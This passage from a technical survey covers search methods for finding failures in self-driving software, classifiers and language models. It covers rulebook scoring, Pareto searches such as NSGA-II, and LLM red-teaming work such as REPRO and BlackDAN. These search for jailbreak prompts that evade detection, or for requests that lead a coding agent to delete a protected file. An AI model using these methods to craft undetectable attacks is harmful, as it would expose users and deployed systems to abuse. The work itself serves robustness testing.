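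Chang and colleagues state the result without proof. They apply it to a comparison that also considers how badly each run breaks each rule, and for that comparison it is false. Suppose that keeping a safe distance ranks above lane keeping. In one run, the car comes three metres too close to another vehicle but stays in its lane. In another, it comes one metre too close and also leaves its lane. Under the rulebook, the first run is worse because it violates the higher rule more, but the error values are 2 for the first run and 3 for the second, which gives the opposite order.

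Ignoring the degree of violation also creates a plateau. A car that breaks no rules has an error value of zero, whether it stayed a centimetre or 50 metres outside the safe distance.

Chang and colleagues tested the new sampler on simulated cars and robots, with priorities that change during a run. For example, a car approaching a stalled vehicle should at first stay in its lane, but avoiding the vehicle takes priority once it is close. Each stretch of a run with fixed priorities has its own sampler. In eight of ten such stretches, the new sampler reached a higher error value on average than the 2021 one. The results varied a good deal. In the first stretch of the stalled-vehicle test, 31% of the new sampler's runs broke a rule, compared with 17% of the old one's. In the last stretch, 57% of the new sampler's runs did, compared with 75% of the old one's.

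The new sampler usually found bad failures more often, but in all ten stretches the worst failures that the two samplers found had the same error value. A third sampler, which spreads its attempts evenly regardless of the results, also reached that value in every stretch.

### Pairs that the rulebook leaves open

The error value also ranks pairs of runs that the rulebook deliberately leaves unranked. Suppose a tester has four rules for the coding agent. Keeping the protected file ranks above keeping the user's other files, which ranks above leaving the code tidy. The fourth rule forbids sending private data to outsiders, and the tester leaves it out of the order because it is hard to compare with the rest.

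| Rule | Rules below it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the protected file | 2 | 4 |
| Keep the other files | 1 | 2 |
| Leave the code tidy | 0 | 1 |
| Send no private data to outsiders | 0 | 1 |

The rulebook does not rank a data leak against any of the other violations. By error value, however, a leak is less serious than deleting any file and exactly as serious as untidy code. The formula therefore gives the lowest importance to a violation that the tester meant to leave unranked.

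The weights also depend on how finely the tester divides the rules. If the tester replaces the tidiness rule with separate rules for indentation, naming and comments, the weight of the protected file rises from 4 to 16, while a data leak still counts for 1.

Ranking runs by a single error value does no harm if the tester needs only one bad failure. Wongpiromsarn (2026) explains in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* that any rulebook can be turned into a strict order without contradicting its existing preferences, and that the best choice under the strict order is still optimal under the original rulebook. Similarly, if it matters only whether each condition is violated, not how badly, no run is a worse failure than the one with the highest error value. But a tester who wants to see both the data leak and the deleted file has to keep both runs, and ranking by a single number doesn't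 reward keeping both.

Very large rulebooks also cause a numerical problem. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, in about a dozen priority groups. If all 200 were in strict order, the top weight would be 2^199. Computers usually store such numbers to about 53 binary digits, so adding the weight of a rule near the bottom to the top weight would not change the stored total.

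### Searching for combinations of violations

Some testers want many different failures, not only the worst one. Luo, Zhang and colleagues, in *Targeting Requirements Violations of Autonomous Driving Systems by Dynamic Evolutionary Search*, call the particular combination of requirements that a run breaks its *violation pattern*. If a car crashes while running a red light, the cause may be different from that of a crash in which it leaves its lane. Their 2021 program, EMOOD, looks for as many patterns as possible. They tested it on a prototype path planner from the carmaker Mazda, with seven requirements at four levels of importance:

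| Level | Requirements |
|---|---|
| 1. Stability | No impossible steering angles |
| 2. Safety | Keep a safe distance from other objects |
| 3. Compliance | Obey the speed limit; stop at red lights; stay in the correct lane |
| 4. Comfort | No large changes in speed; no large changes in acceleration |

A run can break or satisfy each of the seven requirements, so there are 2^7 = 128 patterns. EMOOD ranks them by how critical they are, comparing the number of broken requirements level by level from the top. Patterns with the same number at every level tie, which leaves 48 ranks.

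EMOOD searches for one pattern of violations at a time, starting with the one in which the car breaks all seven requirements. It uses NSGA-III, a Pareto search designed for many objectives, to try to worsen the car's results on the requirements the car breaks in that pattern and improve them on the rest. Unlike the two VerifAI samplers, EMOOD uses graded measurements, so it can make progress before the car breaks any requirement.

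After each round, EMOOD estimates how likely each remaining pattern is to occur. It raises this estimate if it has already found a pattern with the same violations plus others, and lowers it if it has searched for such a pattern and failed. EMOOD then adds each pattern's criticality rank to its likelihood rank and targets the pattern with the lowest total next.

This is a weighted sum with equal weights. A pattern that is 40th for criticality and 10th for likelihood comes before one that is 5th and 60th. Such trade-offs do less harm here than in a fitness function, because EMOOD uses the sum only to choose what to look for next and records every pattern it comes across.

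Luo and colleagues compared EMOOD with three simpler methods in two traffic situations. They repeated each trial of 20,000 simulated runs ten times. The table gives the average number of patterns found.

| Method | Overtaking | Turning right |
|---|---|---|
| Random scenarios | 11.8 | 21.2 |
| Always aim to break all seven requirements | 18.8 | 22.8 |
| Change targets, by criticality alone | 26.0 | 25.6 |
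| Change targets, by criticality and likelihood (EMOOD) | 30.7 | 28.8 |

Taking likelihood into account added 4.7 patterns in one situation and 3.2 in the other, and both increases were statistically significant. This is stronger evidence than the single junction test, although it still comes from only one driving system. Some of the 128 patterns may be impossible, so it is unclear how close EMOOD came to finding all the possible ones.

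Most of the patterns the method found were less critical ones. In overtaking tests, it found an average of 14.3 of the 32 lowest-ranked patterns but only 1.9 of the 32 highest-ranked ones, which combine an impossible steering angle with a breach of the safe distance. The other methods found even fewer of the highest-ranked patterns.

One scenario that EMOOD found shows why lower-priority violations are worth recording. While turning right, the car slightly exceeded the speed limit, braked hard for one vehicle, steered too sharply and hit another vehicle. Luo and colleagues suspected that the planner was not sensitive enough to speeding, so they increased its penalty for exceeding the limit. When they reran the scenario, the car violated no requirements. A report that gave only the most serious violation would have omitted the speeding, which was the clue to the cause.

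### One serious violation against many minor ones

Steering is the only requirement at the top level of EMOOD's ranking, which has an awkward consequence. A run in which the car's only fault is an impossible steering angle ranks as more critical than one in which it breaches the safe distance, speeds, runs a red light, leaves its lane, and changes its speed and acceleration too sharply.

The error value gives the same answer. The weights are 64 for steering, 32 for the safe distance, 4 for each requirement at the third level and 1 for each at the fourth. Violating steering alone scores 64, while violating all six other requirements scores 46. The two methods put all 128 patterns in the same order.

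This ranking may make sense if an impossible steering angle means the planner has stopped working properly, but it makes less sense if the angle is only slightly over the limit and nothing else happens. A tester who disagrees with the result has to change the levels, since no number of lower-level violations can outweigh one at the top.

### How well does a priority order match people's judgement?

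Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) provide a more recent set of driving tests, *ScenicRules*, with 19 rules. These rules have more than 10^35 possible priority orders, so they sort the rules into seven groups and set priorities between groups. A tester can then adapt the order to the situation. For an ambulance on duty, making progress might rank above rules such as staying on the correct side of the road.

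The default order starts with safety-critical rules, followed by road compliance, safety-enhancing rules such as keeping a good distance, predictability to other road users, and precautionary measures. Progress and comfort come last. To check this order, Chang and colleagues used an existing dataset of 92 traffic scenarios in which people had compared pairs of driving paths. They left out progress and comfort because of limitations in the data. The table shows how often each method agreed with people's overall preference.

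| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Earlier rulebook with a decision tree | 78.4% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% |
| ScenicRules, default order | 80.9% |
| ScenicRules, with tuned thresholds in the rules | 81.8% |
| Random forest | 82.3% |

The default order did about as well as the methods that learned from the dataset, although Chang and colleagues had designed it independently. A typical person in the dataset matched the overall preference about 84% of the time, so 80.9% is fairly close to what one person would achieve.

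Choosing a separate order for each scenario raised agreement to 85.1% when the program could swap only neighbouring groups, and to 86.0% when it could swap any two. The safety-critical group stayed at the top in both versions. The program picks the order that best fits people's choices in each scenario, so these figures can't be lower than the default order's and probably overstate how well the orders would match new choices.

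One case does suggest that the best order depends on the situation. When several pedestrians came close to the car, the default order favoured swerving to give them more room, but most people wanted the car to hold its course. The order fitted to that scenario put predictability above distance. Chang and colleagues suggest that it may also matter who caused the lack of space, which the rules don't cover.

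The wording of the rules affects the results too. One change was to decide which vehicles are in front, left or right of the car by the direction it is facing, instead of by the path it is about to take. This reversed only 23 of the rulebook's choices between paths and barely changed agreement with people (81.6%, up from 81.0%), but it changed which rule decided the comparison in 251 cases. Two rulebooks can therefore rank the same run as worse because of different rules, which matters to a tester who sorts failures by the rules they break. Another change, checking only whether the car's centre was on the correct side of the road instead of the whole car, reversed 69 choices and lowered agreement to 79.0%.

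These comparisons test the rules and their order, not the error value. Chang and colleagues used the error value in a separate search for failures by two driving agents. One was a rule-based planner that follows a given path, and the other was a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The search covered 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accidents based on Californian collision reports, with 30 simulated runs of each. In the table, an error value of 1 means a run broke every rule.

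| Scenarios | Driving agent | Runs that broke a rule | Average error value | Different violation patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | Rule-based | 76.6% | 0.127 | 168 |
| Common, vehicles only | Trained | 96.9% | 0.134 | 205 |
| Common, with a pedestrian | Rule-based | 86.4% | 0.124 | 291 |
| Common, with a pedestrian | Trained | 97.7% | 0.161 | 350 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | Rule-based | 99.3% | 0.470 | 144 |
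| Near-accident, vehicles only | Trained | 96.5% | 0.252 | 100 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | Rule-based | 98.0% | 0.265 | 32 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | Trained | 92.7% | 0.105 | 40 |

A run counts as a failure if it breaks any rule, including those on comfort, so the high percentages don't mean that nearly every run was dangerous. The average error value is a better measure of serious failures. When the rules are strictly ordered, the top rule alone accounts for more than half of the maximum error value, so the average depends mainly on how often the agent broke the highest rules. By this measure, the rule-based planner was slightly better than the trained policy in common scenarios but clearly worse in near-accidents.

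Comparing scenarios with and without pedestrians is less reliable, because five of the rules apply only to pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users, and Chang and colleagues warned when they introduced the error value that it may not be comparable across rulebooks. The results also don't show that the priorities helped the search, because they weren't compared with random sampling. With only 30 runs per scenario, the sampler had little opportunity to learn from its rewards.

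The number of patterns is still informative because the same scene can produce very different failures. In one scenario, the car goes straight across a junction while an oncoming vehicle turns left in front of it. The car failed to give way and crashed in one run. In another, it swerved and avoided the crash but ended up outside the drivable area on the wrong side of the road. A search that kept only the run with the highest error value would keep the crash and discard the swerve.

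## Pareto search: keeping every undominated attack

A Pareto search can keep both the crash and the swerve, because each run broke a rule that the other obeyed. It also lets the tester choose weights or priorities after seeing the results. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a set of undominated solutions offers several possible compromises, while a weighting fixed in advance commits the search to one. But a search can keep only a limited number of attacks, so it still needs a rule for choosing among the undominated ones.

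### NSGA-II step by step

The best-known Pareto search is NSGA-II, short for "non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm", which Deb and three colleagues published in 2002. It keeps a fixed number of attacks, *N*, and repeats five steps:

1. Make *N* new attacks by mixing features of the current ones and adding small random changes, then run them.
2. Put the old and new attacks in one pool and sort it into fronts. The first front contains every attack that nothing in the pool dominates. Set those aside, and the undominated attacks among the rest form the second front, and so on.
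3. Fill the *N* places for the next round one front at a time, until a front has more attacks than there are places left.
4. Fill those last places with the least crowded attacks from that front.
5. Choose parents by repeatedly drawing two attacks at random. The one from the better front wins, or the less crowded one if both come from the same front. Then return to step 1.

To measure crowding around an attack, the program sorts the attacks in a front by their score on each objective, takes the gap between the attack's two neighbours, and divides it by the front's range on that objective. The sum of these scaled gaps across all objectives is the attack's *crowding distance*. An attack at either end of a sorted list has only one neighbour, so the program gives it an infinite distance and keeps it before the others.

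Suppose the pool consists of the five attacks on the coding agent and there is room for three. A, B, C and E make up the first front, and D makes up the second. The first front alone has more attacks than there is room for, so the search uses crowding to choose which three of them to keep.

| Attack | Gap on *R* | Gap on *H* | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | End of the line | End of the line | Infinite |
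| E | End of the line | End of the line | Infinite |
| B | 0.80 ÷ 0.81 = 0.99 | 0.80 ÷ 0.88 = 0.91 | 1.90 |
| A | 0.46 ÷ 0.81 = 0.57 | 0.43 ÷ 0.88 = 0.49 | 1.06 |

NSGA-II keeps C, E and B, which no weighted sum could select. It drops A but keeps E, which makes almost the same request as A and has less effect on the agent. E survives because it has the highest *R*. If NSGA-II could keep only two attacks, it would keep C and E, the two most lopsided.

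### What NSGA-III changes

Deb and Jain published NSGA-III in 2014 for problems with more than three objectives, where crowding distance is a poor measure of how spread out the attacks are. It mainly changes step 4. The program starts with a set of evenly spread *reference directions*, each representing a different balance between the objectives. It rescales the scores, matches each attack to the nearest direction, and fills the last places from the directions that have the fewest attacks so far.

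With two objectives and three directions, one direction favours *R*, one favours *H* and one weights them equally. A and E both match the direction that favours *R*, B matches the equally weighted one, and C matches the one that favours *H*. The program keeps the closest attack for each direction, which again gives E, B and C. It keeps E rather than A because E has the best *R* on the front and so lies exactly on the direction that favours *R*.

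### Harmless attacks never leave the front

Both programs keep E, and it may remain even after the search finds better attacks. Suppose the search finds a sixth attack, F, with an *R* of 0.80 and an *H* of 1. The request is fairly ordinary and the agent deletes the file, which is what the tester wanted. F dominates B, C and D, but not A or E, because both are slightly more realistic. The front now consists of A, E and F, and the program still uses all three as parents, although A and E barely affect the agent.

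Only an attack that is at least as realistic and at least as harmful can remove E. In the extreme case, a completely ordinary request that the agent handles perfectly has an *R* of 1 and an *H* of 0. It stays on the front until the search finds an equally ordinary request that causes some harm, which may never happen.

Thresholds remove most of these attacks. If *R* counts only up to 0.4, B dominates A, D and E. C stays because its *H* is higher than B's.

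Another remedy is to add constraints. The program then follows Deb's constraint rules, except that it uses Pareto dominance instead of a single objective to compare attacks that meet every constraint. The table shows the first front under each rule, before and after the search finds F.

| Rule | Before F | After F |
|---|---|---|
| Plain dominance | A, B, C, E | A, E, F |
| *R* counts only up to 0.4 | B, C | F |
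| *H* must be at least 0.3 | B, C | F |
| *R* must be at least 0.4 and *H* at least 0.3 | B | F |

When no attack has met the constraints yet, the search falls back on a weighted sum. Suppose the tester requires an *R* of at least 0.4 and an *H* of 1, which is the unwanted behaviour itself. Before the search finds F, every attack fails, so the program ranks them by total shortfall: C (0.40), B (0.55), D (0.60), A (0.90) and E (0.98). Total shortfall is a sum with equal weights, so Pareto ranking has no effect until an attack meets both constraints. The tester can avoid this by starting with a lower constraint on *H* and raising it as the search improves.

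A tester can also focus the search on a preferred region, using a variant called R-NSGA-III. The tester names one or more points, such as 0.7 on both objectives, and the program concentrates its reference directions around them. B is the attack on the front closest to that point, so the search would keep more attacks like B and fewer like E. The tester can be less certain about a point than about a threshold, because a poorly chosen point shifts the search without ruling anything out.

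### Each extra objective weakens the ranking

Pareto dominance becomes less useful as the number of objectives grows. Take two random attacks, X and Y, and *m* objectives that are independent of each other and never tie. X has an even chance of being better on each objective, so it is better on all of them with probability (1/2)^*m*. The same is true of Y. The chance that either dominates the other is therefore

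2 × (1/2)^*m* = 2^(1 − *m*)

The table also gives the average size of the first front among 100 such attacks, which follows from the same assumptions.

| Objectives | Chance that one attack dominates the other | Undominated attacks out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5 |
| 3 | 25% | 14 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 28 |
| 7 | 1.6% | 73 |

With seven objectives, nearly three quarters of the attacks are on the first front at the start of the search. Sorting into fronts then does little to narrow down which attacks to keep, so selection depends mostly on crowding or reference directions, which favour unusual attacks. This *dilution* is one reason to be careful about adding objectives such as brevity. If a tester would never keep an attack just because it is short, length should be a tiebreaker or a limit instead of an objective.

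Real objectives are seldom independent. Dilution is milder when objectives tend to rise together and worse when they conflict. In the shared example, only one of the ten pairs is comparable (B dominates D), compared with an average of five for two independent objectives.

### One attack for each target

So far the objectives have been qualities that the tester wants in the same attack. In other tests, each objective is a separate target. For example, a tester may want one scenario in which a car hits a pedestrian and another in which it runs a stop sign. A third scenario in which the car nearly does both is undominated, but it adds nothing once the other two exist. In such tests, the search should look for the best attack on each target separately.

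Neither approach guarantees variety. As Dong and colleagues point out, solutions that balance the objectives differently may still behave in much the same way.

Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues built such a search in 2018, in *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*. They tested two versions of a self-driving system from the company IEE with four functions: cruise control, traffic-sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking. These functions can conflict, as when cruise control commands acceleration to follow the car ahead while pedestrian protection commands braking. An integration component selects which command the car follows, and the researchers looked for cases where it selected badly.

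Their program, FITEST, varies the starting positions and speeds of the car, the car ahead and a pedestrian, along with the pedestrian's direction, the position of a traffic sign and the thickness of the fog. It has one objective for each combination of a branch in the integration component's decision logic and a safety requirement. Twenty branches and five requirements would give 100 objectives, far too many for Pareto dominance to rank anything.

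Each objective is a nested score, like those for the highway autopilot. Lower is better:

| What happened at a given moment | Score |
|---|---|
| The component did not use this branch | 2 + distance from using it |
| It used the branch but did not unsafely override the function responsible for the requirement | 1 + distance from doing so |
| It unsafely overrode the function, but the car met the requirement | Distance from breaking the requirement |
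| All three conditions held | 0 |

An unsafe override means, for example, that the component brakes less hard than the pedestrian protection command requires. The distances have different units, so the program replaces each distance *x* with *x*/(*x* + 1), which lies between 0 and 1. A run's score is the lowest value it reaches at any moment.

FITEST keeps the closest test for each target it hasn't yet reached. When a test's distance to a target reaches zero, the program stores the test and drops the target from the search. The number of tests in the search therefore never exceeds the number of unreached targets, and it tends to shrink. This saves time when one simulation can take minutes. In early trials, MOSA, the older algorithm on which FITEST is based, took more than 24 hours to complete ten rounds of 50 tests each.

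If a tester treated *R* and *H* as two targets, this rule would keep E and C, the best attack on each target, and discard B. The rule works in FITEST because each failure has a single objective that includes all its conditions.

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues compared the full score with two simpler ones. They ran each search 20 times for 12 hours and counted a failure only if the responsible function met the requirement when it ran alone. The table gives the average number of failures found.

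| Score | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Use every branch | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Use every branch and break every requirement there | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Full score, including the unsafe override | 5.9 | 7.2 |

Every search used all the branches, so reaching a branch was not the difficult part. The second and third scores differ only in the override step, and adding it more than doubled the number of failures. IEE's engineers examined four randomly chosen failures and confirmed they were real and previously unknown.

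This is good evidence for the nested score, but it doesn't show whether keeping one test per target beats a Pareto search, because all three scores used the same search algorithm. For that choice, the researchers relied on earlier studies in which MOSA did better than other algorithms at testing small units of ordinary software.

EMOOD, the driving test that looks for many combinations of violations, takes a middle course by using NSGA-III on one combination at a time.

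### Altered loan applications and malware

Researchers have also used Pareto search to attack classifiers, altering an input so that the model gives the wrong answer. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) worked with data that must obey rules. For instance, the monthly payment on a loan follows from the amount, the interest rate and the term, so an attack can't change one of these figures alone.

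Their program, MoEvA2, uses R-NSGA-III to minimise three objectives:

- the probability that the model gives to the correct answer
- the distance between the altered input and the original
- the total amount by which the altered input breaks the rules of the data.

An alteration succeeds if it changes the model's answer, stays within a set distance of the original input, and breaks no rules. The search starts from copies of the original input, which already obeys every rule. The table shows the share of original inputs for which the search met these conditions separately and together. The middle column also requires the altered input to be within the distance limit.

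| Model and data | Fooled the model | Obeyed the rules | Did both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, loans | 99.9% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Neural network, botnet traffic | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random forest, loans | 61.8% | 99.98% | 41.5% |
| Random forest, botnet traffic | 7.6% | 100% | 5.4% |
| Random forest, malware | 100% | 100% | 39.3% |
| Random forest, phishing addresses | 32.1% | 100% | 31.9% |

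The malware result shows how a Pareto search can fail when conditions conflict. For every malicious file, MoEvA2 found a version that fooled the model and a version that obeyed the rules, but for about six files in ten it never found one that did both. In the shared example, this corresponds to finding A and C but not F.

The search also needed enough rounds to succeed reliably. Against the neural network for botnet traffic, its success rate rose from 13% after 100 rounds to 99% after 500.

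Simonetto and colleagues compared MoEvA2 with an attack that follows the model's gradient, the direction in which small changes most increase its error. This attack subtracts the penalties for broken rules from the error, so it optimises a sum. It succeeded on 9.9% of the loans and on none of the botnet traffic, which had 360 rules whose gradients could point in different directions. MoEvA2 did far better, but it replaces both the sum with Pareto dominance and the small gradient steps with an evolutionary search that explores widely. The comparison did not include an evolutionary search that optimises the sum, so it does not show how much each change contributed.

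### A front with a limited size

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, found a way to keep the front small. Their program, HydraText, replaces words in a text, such as a film review, until a classifier assigns it a different label. Its two main objectives are to maximise one minus the probability of the correct label, a score fixed at 1 once the label changes, and to minimise the number of changed words. When two versions are equal on both, HydraText prefers the one closer in meaning to the original.

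For a text of *n* words, the front holds at most *n* + 1 versions, so a 20-word review has at most 21. If two versions both have three changed words, one of them misleads the classifier at least as well as the other. That version is then at least as good on both objectives, so the program drops the other. This leaves at most one version for each possible number of changed words, from 0 to *n*.

The front also contains at most one successful attack. All successes score 1 on the first objective, so the one that changes the fewest words dominates the rest. The program can return that attack, and nobody has to choose from the front at the end. If successes could score above 1, an attack that misled the classifier more strongly could stay on the front despite changing more words.

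The unaltered text always stays on the front, because no other version has zero changed words. The same effect protects E, but here it does little harm and may even help, because the original takes up only one place and the versions with few changes are starting points for finding a successful attack that changes fewer words than the current best.

HydraText can also work when the classifier returns only its answer, without probabilities. The first objective then rewards failed versions for having more changed words, while the second still rewards them for having fewer. As a result, no failed version dominates another with a different number of changes. The program makes random changes to all the failed versions until one succeeds. Liu and colleagues report that HydraText succeeded more often than an existing method in all 15 combinations of dataset and classifier, though it needed about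 20% more queries on average.

With probabilities available, HydraText matched or beat the success rates of all four other attacks tested in nine of the same 15 combinations. Its successful texts stayed closest in meaning to the originals in all 15 and had the smallest share of changed words in 14. In a separate check, five volunteers read film reviews altered by HydraText and two other attacks. They judged that 78% of HydraText's reviews kept their original sentiment, against 67% and 63% for the others.

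The smaller changes are unsurprising, because HydraText was the only program compared that optimised for both few changes and similar meaning throughout its search. The success rates are even weaker evidence for Pareto selection, because HydraText can replace a word, restore it or swap one replacement for another, while its rivals generally make only one kind of change. Liu and colleagues suspect that this wider range of changes explains its success, but they didn't test a version with the same kinds of change and a single objective.

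### Attacks on language models

*BlackDAN* (2024) used NSGA-II to search for prompts that draw harmful replies from language models, are hard to detect and stay relevant to the original request.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, describe a more elaborate search. A language model with seven billion parameters writes and combines prompts, and the program scores each prompt on four objectives:

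- *Success* is the share of harmful tasks for which the prompt works in at least one setting. The settings are no system prompt, a short instruction to be a helpful assistant, and a strict safety instruction.
- *Transfer* is the share of all combinations of task and setting in which it works.
- *Detectability* is the number of suspicious words from a fixed list, with fewer being better.
- *Length* is the number of tokens, with fewer being better.

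A prompt that works on every task but in only one of the three settings has a success score of 100% and a transfer score of 33%. None of the objectives measures whether an ordinary user would send the prompt, so a prompt can avoid every word on the list and still be very strange.

To choose parents, the program first finds the strict Pareto front. If this has fewer than three members, it relaxes the rule and excludes a prompt only if another is at least 5% better on every objective. If there are still too few, it adds the next-best prompts, ranked lexicographically by success, transfer, detectability and then length. It keeps at most six. The program then fills three of the 24 places in the next population with prompts from the front and the other 21 by a single overall fitness score.

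The rule allows parents that never succeed. A one-word prompt that never works is as short as possible and contains no suspicious words, so longer prompts can't dominate it, however well they work.

Alotaibi and Ahmed report a success rate of 100% on 36 language models, all from 2025 or earlier. Each search continued until the program's own judge accepted a reply, so the figure means that every search eventually produced a reply that passed this judge. They copied the results of rival methods from earlier papers, which used other judges and often other versions of the models. The query budgets also differed. One rival was designed for about 20 queries per task and another used up to 10,000, while REPRO needed a median of 24 and a maximum of 5,589 in the runs with surviving records.

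The median of 24 equals the size of the starting population. In more than half of those searches, a prompt in the first batch succeeded before the program had selected any parents, so Pareto selection can't have contributed to these successes. Most runs also began with some prompts that had worked on earlier tasks.

Even in the longer searches, the four objectives gave little guidance. The experiments used only one setting, which made transfer identical to success. Most searches also covered one task at a time and stopped at the first success, so every earlier prompt scored zero on both success and transfer. Only length, suspicious words and a bonus of up to 0.1 for near misses could distinguish between those prompts. The bonus, which was the part of the score that tracked progress towards success, was itself a weighted sum of signs such as partial compliance and a weak refusal.

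A smaller experiment looked for one prompt that would work on 50 tasks. The success objective is more informative here, because a prompt can succeed on some of the tasks. The search succeeded on all 50 tasks for each of three models, after 26, 89 and 193 rounds. The experiment didn't compare selection rules.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also removed parts of the program one at a time and tested each version on 50 tasks, with at most 100 rounds per task and no prompts saved from earlier searches.

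| Version | Success on GPT-4o-mini | Success on Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Full program | 100% | 98% |
| No analysis of refusals | 100% | 94% |
| No combining of parents | 90% | 90% |
| Random choice of strategy for new prompts | 88% | 90% |
| No reserved places for the best prompts | 90% | 94% |

Each version ran only once, and in individual comparisons none differed significantly from the full program after correction for multiple comparisons. A joint test found significant differences among the five versions on GPT-4o-mini but not on Llama.

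Every version kept Pareto selection. Removing the reserved places comes closest to testing it, since those places go to prompts from the front, but reserving them for the prompts with the highest weighted sums might help just as much. Alotaibi and Ahmed say that they evaluated only attack success and report no Pareto front, so they present the multi-objective part as built but untested. A direct test would be easy to add, because REPRO already contains a lexicographic order for filling empty places. Ranking every prompt by that order, with the rest of the program unchanged, would show what the front contributes.

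## Diversity: a goal for the set of attacks, not for one attack

REPRO could stop as soon as one prompt worked on a task, but many testers want a collection of attacks that bring out different failures. Diversity is harder to score than realism or harm because it is a property of the whole collection. Each new attack the search finds can change the novelty of earlier attacks, but not their *R* or *H*.

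Suppose that instead of B, the search finds two near-copies, B1 and B2. Both ask the coding agent to tidy a folder, and only the folder's name differs. Each scores 0.45 on both *R* and *H*, so each beats A, C, D and E under the minimum or the product. A program with room for two attacks keeps B1 and B2, although a tester who has read B1 learns almost nothing from B2.

Here, an attack's novelty is one minus its similarity to the most similar attack already in the collection. Suppose the collection holds only A and C, and the search finds B1 and then B2, which is nearly identical to B1. B1 might score 0.60, and B2 would then score 0.02. If the search had found B2 first, the scores would be swapped. A program that later rescores both against the whole collection gives each of them 0.02 and may delete both, leaving no attack of that kind. To prevent this, it has to delete one and then rescore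 the other.

The crowding distance in NSGA-II also depends on the other attacks, but it measures gaps between scores. It therefore treats two very different requests as duplicates if they have the same pair of scores, such as 0.45 and 0.45.

### When only success counts

Near-copies are a particular problem when the attacking model learns from its successes. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reproduced a loss of variety that *Learning to Attack and Defend* had reported. In each round, the attacker writes 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful requests. A judge marks every prompt as a success or a failure, and this mark is the attacker's only reward. After every second round, the system under test trains on the successful attacks and learns to refuse them.

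Tava measured variety with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. In all three runs, the average distance between prompts for the same request fell to 61–63% of its original value after 24 rounds, while the share of requests for which the first prompt worked rose from at most 4% to 58–85%. Part of the fall in distance occurred because the prompts grew longer, and long texts tend to lie closer together. Among prompts of similar length, the distance fell to 68–72% of its original value.

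An attacker may lose variety because the system under test learns to refuse most approaches, leaving only a few that work. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tested this by also training an attacker against a system that never changed. That attacker lost variety sooner, keeping 50% after 12 rounds, compared with 89% when the system was also learning. After 24 rounds, the attacker kept 52% against the unchanging system and 55% against the learning one. Halving the attacker's learning rate preserved more variety (71%), but fewer prompts succeeded.

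By the end, at least 80% of the prompts in both full-speed versions began with the same four words. Prompts with this opening succeeded about 60% of the time, and the others about 50%. The attacker had almost abandoned approaches that still worked half the time in favour of one that worked slightly more often. Each version was run only once, so Tava treats the success-only reward as the likely but unproven cause of the narrowing.

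### A bonus for novelty

The most direct remedy is to add a novelty bonus to the reward. The tester then has to decide what the program compares each attack with, what counts as similar, and how large the bonus should be.

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, the program compares each new attack with a fixed set that the untrained attacker wrote beforehand, and gives difference from this set the same weight as success. A fixed set is convenient because an attack's novelty never changes, but the bonus doesn't penalise repetition. If B1 and B2 are both unlike the reference attacks, they both get the full bonus, as would any further copies.

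In one setup, the bonus slightly lowered success on the goals used in training but raised it on new goals, and the successful attacks were more varied than the untrained model's. In another, which used the settings that had worked best without a bonus, training collapsed and very few attacks succeeded. Each result comes from a single run. The researchers also tried only equal weights, so a smaller bonus might have avoided the collapse.

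Similarity is hard to define because a measure can pick up the wrong kind of variety. In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) used embeddings to compare pairs of attack prompts. With one embedding model and one list of strategies, similarity averaged 0.65 for prompts that made the same harmful request with different strategies, and 0.35 for prompts that used the same strategy for different requests. A bonus for distance between embeddings therefore mainly rewards changing the request. They wanted varied strategies, so before measuring distance they removed the part of each embedding that identifies the request.

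Other testers want varied topics, and for them a bonus for new wording fails in the opposite way, because an attacker can get it without changing topic. In *RedTopic*, Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that an earlier attacker with such a bonus kept writing about assassins. Compared with an attacker rewarded only for harm, its wording was more varied (0.21 against 0.15) but its topics were less varied (0.011 against 0.021). Ding and colleagues instead compared topics using the internal representations of a safety classifier, which has learned to distinguish kinds of harm, and their attacker scored 0.139 for topic variety. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports a similar problem, in which attackers could satisfy a reward for diverse strategies by rewording a few of them.

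The size of the bonus raises the familiar problem of one objective making up for another. Ding and colleagues combine harm and topic novelty with a harmonic mean:

score = 2 × harm × novelty / (harm + novelty)

This formula gives 0.18 for values of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.5 for two values of 0.5. Like the product, it gives a low score to an attack that does badly on either objective. When Ding and colleagues kept the objectives separate, the diversity scores outweighed the harm score.

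Song and colleagues give diversity bonuses only to attacks that pass a threshold for effectiveness. They tested this on 30 harmful requests with five attempts at each. Setting the threshold to zero raised diversity from 0.26 to 0.32, but the success rate of first attempts fell from 66.7% to 41.3%. Even with the threshold, the size of the bonus matters. Roughly doubling the weight on diversity cut the share of requests with at least one success in five attempts from 93% to 73%.

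Song and colleagues compared equal numbers of successful attacks on three recent commercial models. With moderate weights, the method used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct strategies as SEMA, the attacker that Feng and colleagues had trained for effectiveness alone.

### Novelty as a Pareto objective

A Pareto search can treat novelty as a separate objective, so the tester doesn't have to set a weight. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, did this with INDAGO-Nexus, a program that tests agents trained by reinforcement learning. It builds a collection of scenarios as follows:

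1. A small model predicts from a scenario's settings how likely the agent is to fail, which avoids running a simulation.
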